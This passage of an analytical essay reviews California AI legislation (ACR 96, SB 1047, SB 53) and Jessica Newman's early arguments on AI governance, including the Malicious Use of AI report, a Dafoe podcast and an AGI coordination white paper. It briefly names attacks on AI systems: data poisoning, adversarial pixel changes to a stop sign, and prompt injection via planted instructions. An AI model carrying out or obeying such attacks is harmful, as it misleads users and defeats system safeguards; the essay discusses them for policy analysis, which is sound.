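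The Assembly adopted ACR 96 by 74 votes to none on 14 August 2023. Nine days later the Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee, and it got no further, according to Plural Policy's *ACR 96* (2023), a legislative tracking page. AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), an entry in a database of AI legislation, lists the resolution as enacted on 30 November 2024. This is almost certainly a mistake, because there is no record of a Senate vote and that date was the last day of the two-year session, when unfinished measures lapse.

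By then the legislature had moved on to binding rules. In 2024 it passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to adopt safeguards against critical harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and set up a group of experts to suggest a policy for such models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) traces the next bill, SB 53, to that veto. Newsom signed it in 2025, and it has been in force since January 2026.

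SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) from the trade news site The Paypers. While legislators were still working on the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the attorney general would be able to seek civil penalties. A developer that rushes out a model to beat a rival goes against the Asilomar principle on race avoidance, but this has no legal consequence. If the developer then keeps quiet about a serious incident, it can break SB 53, and the state can take it to court.

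SB 53 also drew industry opposition, which ACR 215 had not. Two technology industry groups opposed it outright, and the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade organisations opposed it unless it was amended. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, presented it as a modest step, saying in his press release that it "codifies these voluntary commitments", meaning safety practices that several developers had already adopted.

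SB 53 thus turned soft law into binding law, but that soft law was the companies' own practices, and nothing suggests that the bill grew out of ACR 215. FLI was not one of the bill's three sponsors. In *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation*, Kleinman (2025), the institute's head of US policy, applauded Newsom on its behalf for signing the bill.

### A treaty sought and an endorsement won

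FLI got the resolution but not the treaty, mainly because California's legislators could approve of the principles in ACR 215 without giving up anything, while a ban would have required Russia and the United States to give up weapons they wanted to build.

The voting rules made the difference larger. ACR 215 needed only a majority in each house, and it met no opposition. In 2026, a majority in Geneva supported the weapons treaty, which would have been enough to start negotiations under California's rules. Even then, a treaty would not have bound any country that refused to ratify it.

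## Newman's early arguments about governing AI

When Newman welcomed California's resolution at the end of August 2018, she presented shared norms as a way to counteract an AI race. She explained her thinking more fully that month in the podcast interview with Allan Dafoe. Her February article mostly covers another team's report but includes a few judgements of her own. She also co-wrote, with nine others, a white paper on how great powers could coordinate over advanced AI. UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published her 2019 report, *Toward AI Security*, so it belongs to her work at Berkeley rather than at FLI.

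### The malicious use of AI

In *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI* (Cussins, 2018), Newman summarised *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), a 100-page report that 26 authors from 14 institutions had released the week before. The report grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017. It covered only deliberate harm from AI that already existed or was plausible within five years, and left out unintended harms such as mass unemployment or the effects of an AI race.

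Much of their argument is about the cost of labour. Someone who wants to trick people into revealing their passwords can send one generic message to a million people, nearly all of whom will ignore it. Or they can research one person's friends and colleagues and write a message that seems to come from one of them, which works much better but takes skilled labour. If AI does the research and writing, the attacker can send tailored messages to everybody, including people who were not worth the effort before.

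Brundage and colleagues expected AI to make many other attacks cheaper in the same way. They also expected new kinds of attack, including faked recordings of a person's voice and attacks on AI systems themselves. For example, an attacker could "poison" the data a system learns from so that the system makes mistakes, or change a few pixels in an image of a stop sign so that a self-driving car fails to recognise it.

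They divided the threats into three domains, which overlap. Newman's article lists possible countermeasures for each:

| Domain | Examples of threats | Countermeasures in Newman's article |
|---|---|---|
| Digital security | Automated hacking, tailored phishing | Rewards for hackers who find and report flaws, more consumer awareness |
| Physical security | Drone swarms, deliberately crashed self-driving cars | Regulation of hardware, a ban on sales of lethal autonomous weapons |
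| Political security | Mass surveillance, targeted propaganda, fabricated videos | Certificates of authenticity for images and video, detection of fake news, encryption |

The report has four main recommendations:

- Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers to investigate and prevent malicious uses.
- AI researchers should take seriously that others can use their work for harm, let this influence what they study, and warn the relevant people when they foresee a harmful application.
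- The AI field should borrow good practice from fields with more experience of such problems, such as computer security.
- More kinds of experts and affected groups should join the discussion.

Newman pointed out that these recommendations identify areas for further work rather than specific policies. The first is close to the Asilomar principle on exchange between researchers and policymakers, and she returned to it in August.

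Her judgements are few and nearly all favourable. She thought the report moved the discussion forward and liked its fictional scenarios as a way for policymakers to explore possible futures. In one of them, an assassin hides a bomb in an office cleaning robot, which joins a ministry's own robots and kills the finance minister. The police trace the robot to a shop in Potsdam, where the buyer paid cash, and have no further leads. Newman took this as a reason to consider registration requirements for robots. Registration would help in that case only if shops checked the buyer's identity and the assassin could not steal a robot instead.

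She was also more alarmed than Brundage and colleagues. She wrote that AI-enabled attacks "will outpace traditional cyberattacks", whereas they predicted more effective attacks if nobody developed adequate defences. They left open whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in the long run. Newman also said the technology was "advancing exponentially". Brundage and colleagues described rapid progress too, but they cautioned against expecting much in the near term on any particular task, and noted that much of robotics had changed far less than image recognition.

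The forecasts about digital security have held up well. In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest for programs that attacked other systems while defending themselves, and the winner did badly against human experts. Two years later Brundage and his 25 co-authors, including Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, still knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. By 2026 Anthropic had judged the cyber capabilities of its Mythos Preview model too dangerous to release publicly, according to Rosen and Covino in *After Mythos*, a memo on national security. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reportedly had similar capabilities. The five years covered by the forecasts had passed by then, but Brundage and his colleagues had said that hacking tools might take some time to outperform people.

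Brundage and colleagues were also right that AI systems would become targets. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) includes poisoned data among current threats. Cisco sells security products and so has an interest in making the threats look serious, but data poisoning was already a known technique in 2018. The report also lists prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an AI system reads. Brundage and colleagues foresaw the general problem but did not name prompt injection among the weaknesses of AI systems.

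### Can policy keep up with AI?

Dafoe, another of the 26 authors, gave several reasons for caution about regulation on the Future of Life Institute's podcast in August. The next generation of a technology is hard to forecast, and its effects on industries and politics are even harder. Officials may write a rule for an older version of the technology, or without understanding the current one, and the rule may be out of date by the time it takes effect. He still considered regulation essential in some cases. Markets can fail to protect consumers or treat people fairly, and he thought AI might also increase inequality and create monopolies.

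Conn then asked what to do about a technology that moves faster than a bureaucracy can. Dafoe answered in terms of externalities, which are effects on people outside a transaction, such as pollution from a factory. Where the effects of AI are local, he wanted towns or even smaller groups to set their own rules, so that everyone could see which rules worked best. But he thought most of the effects were international. Governments would then have to agree on a policy with their neighbours and could not learn from local trial and error, and a mistake would do much more harm.

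Newman said she wanted to "push back a little bit on this idea". She argued that AI research is a human activity, and that the people and institutions doing it already make political and ethical decisions when they choose what to build and how. For example, engineers who build software to rank job applicants have to decide which past employees count as successful. That decision affects who gets hired, and the engineers make it long before any legislature discusses the software. Newman therefore wanted people to treat policy and ethics as part of the design process, instead of always seeing them as opposed to the technology. She called for better communication between technologists and policymakers, and for social scientists to join them. Dafoe said he agreed.

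Dafoe and Newman could easily agree because they were answering different questions. Dafoe asked how governments could write good rules and at what level, while Newman asked who influences a system before any rules exist. Her answer would partly help with his problem, since officials who regularly talk to engineers are less likely to write rules for outdated technology.

Good design alone does not solve the problem of externalities, though. A company may know that a design harms outsiders and keep it anyway, because the company itself isn't harmed. A social scientist on the design team can object, but without a rule the company can ignore the objection. Newman did not propose to rely on design alone. "I don't think we should be scared of regulation," she had said earlier in the interview.

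### Norms and outside checks

Dafoe thought the leading AI companies were well placed to set good norms, and that many were already doing so. His main example was Google's parent company, Alphabet, which he praised for developing self-driving cars carefully, opposing aggressive patent lawsuits, and employing researchers who worked on fairness and on understanding what happens inside neural networks. Without Alphabet, he said, groups like FLI would have wanted to pay for some of this research. He proposed a norm that the companies making the most money from AI have a responsibility to set an example. He said others should praise the companies that do this well and criticise those that don't, and use "other instruments" later if criticism is not enough.

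Newman agreed, and added that small companies could lead too. A few days earlier, an AI marketing company had published an ethics policy, promising to act against bias and not to exploit people's negative emotions. The company thought every AI business should have such a policy.

But she did not want to leave the matter to companies. A handful of them had made most of the major advances, more so than with earlier technologies, and their published principles did not cover every important issue, though Newman did not say which were missing. She wanted governments, academics and nonprofits to point out the gaps and hold the companies to account. Her general point is strong, because a company that writes its own principles can leave out whatever would hurt it most, or remove a commitment, as Google later did with autonomous weapons.

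She similarly called norms a first step towards trust and said she did not want to overstate their importance. She thought somebody also had to check that they "aren't just kind of disappearing into the ether". She cited the Asilomar Principles as a good example of norms, but by her own standard they were unfinished, since FLI had no system for checking whether signatories followed them.

### Trust, procurement and public investment

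Both guests considered public trust important, but for different reasons. Dafoe was mainly concerned with how distrust would affect the industry. Many AI services need large numbers of users willing to share their data. If people don't trust a company with their data, they may avoid its services or support badly designed restrictions, and start-ups will find it harder to get established. He concluded that a country that wants a strong AI industry should care about trust even for selfish reasons.

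Newman was more concerned with trust in governments. She said policymakers should not assume that the public will trust their response to AI, so she recommended France's public consultation as a model. Consultation plausibly builds trust, but the French strategy was only a few months old, and Newman had no evidence that the interviews had made the French trust it more. Consultation can also lower trust if the government then ignores what people say.

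In the interview, Newman raised two ways for governments to influence AI without regulating it. One is public investment, which affects what kinds of systems researchers develop. The other is procurement, where governments can set standards for the AI they buy for their own services. For example, if a welfare agency buys software only from suppliers that have tested it for bias, a company that wants the contract has to do the tests.

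Procurement also partly addresses Dafoe's worry about speed, though neither of them made the connection. An agency can change its requirements each time it signs a contract, which is usually much easier than amending a statute. But procurement affects only companies that want to sell to the government, so a company that makes its money from advertising to consumers can ignore the requirements. An agency without technical staff also may not know what to ask for.

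Finally, Newman argued that technical fixes would not be enough to make AI safe and beneficial. She saw people's decisions about where to use AI, and for what purposes, as social and political, and wanted governments and civil society to take part in them alongside industry.

### The AI race

The malicious-use report had left out races between developers, but Dafoe told Conn that they were the most important issue for the coming decades. Researchers compete for prestige, companies for markets, and countries for jobs, tax revenue and military advantage. He gave the example of a company that rushes out a self-driving car. If the car is unsafe, some people will die in separate accidents, but if someone can hack every car of that model at once, the company may have created a weapon of mass destruction.

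Newman described the race between countries to lead in AI. Vladimir Putin had told students that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and the United States, China and Britain all wanted to lead. She expected the need for international cooperation and better safety controls to grow as AI became more general. She saw the first signs of cooperation in agreements such as the G7's, and hoped these would eventually outweigh the competition. But more general AI would also be more valuable, so the incentive to race could grow just as fast as the need to cooperate. Dafoe was less hopeful and thought everyone would probably move faster than was good for them.

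### The great-powers white paper

*Artificial General Intelligence*, a white paper by Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues, discusses how such cooperation might come about. It is based on the Foresight Institute's June 2018 strategy meeting, which had about 50 participants. Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute is the lead author, and Newman is one of the ten listed authors. No section is credited to Newman, and the proposals are the group's. She may have drafted a passage on national strategies, since it covers the same ground as her policy resource and mentions FLI's digest of those strategies, but this is a guess.

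The authors first recommend cooperating early on concrete, low-stakes issues to build trust and set precedents for harder negotiations. For example, they expected China to have zones for fully autonomous driving about five years before the United States. American officials could learn from China's experience with liability and safety, and the two governments would get used to working together. This is a more practical version of Newman's hope. But success here would not be strong evidence that the two countries could agree to slow down work on AGI, because neither loses much by comparing notes on cars, whereas slowing down could mean losing the race.

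Under another proposal, researchers and companies would establish informal safety norms, and developers would shun those who broke them. Governments would add official enforcement later. Newman's description of norms as a first step fits this sequence. But Duettmann and colleagues doubted that this approach would be enough for AGI, because social pressure works best when little is at stake and people can learn from their mistakes.

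They also suggest that countries compete to make AI predictable and secure rather than more capable. This would use national pride instead of fighting it. But a race needs a way to tell who is winning, and they say elsewhere in the paper that progress on safety is harder to measure than progress on capabilities. They recommend more concrete research agendas, partly so that junior researchers can work on safety and have results to show.

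On openness, Duettmann and colleagues draw on a mathematical model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each can speed up by skipping safety precautions. A team that knows it is far ahead can be careful and still expect to win. If the teams know they are level, each has a reason to skip more precautions to get ahead. Information about rivals can therefore make a race more dangerous, although Duettmann and colleagues thought that in practice sharing it would mostly build trust. Newman wanted her map of national strategies to encourage transparency. By this reasoning, publishing a strategy is probably safe, but publishing exactly how close a laboratory is to AGI might not be.

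The most serious problem for Newman's approach is monitoring, which she considered necessary for norms to work. The white paper compares AGI with nuclear weapons and the space race. Satellites can observe nuclear plants and rocket sites, and bombs require different materials from civilian uses. Dangerous AI projects are harder to tell apart from useful ones, and nobody knew how much hardware AGI would need. Duettmann and colleagues therefore questioned whether anyone could reliably monitor all the developers. If they were right, a government that agreed to slow down could not reliably tell whether its rivals had done the same.
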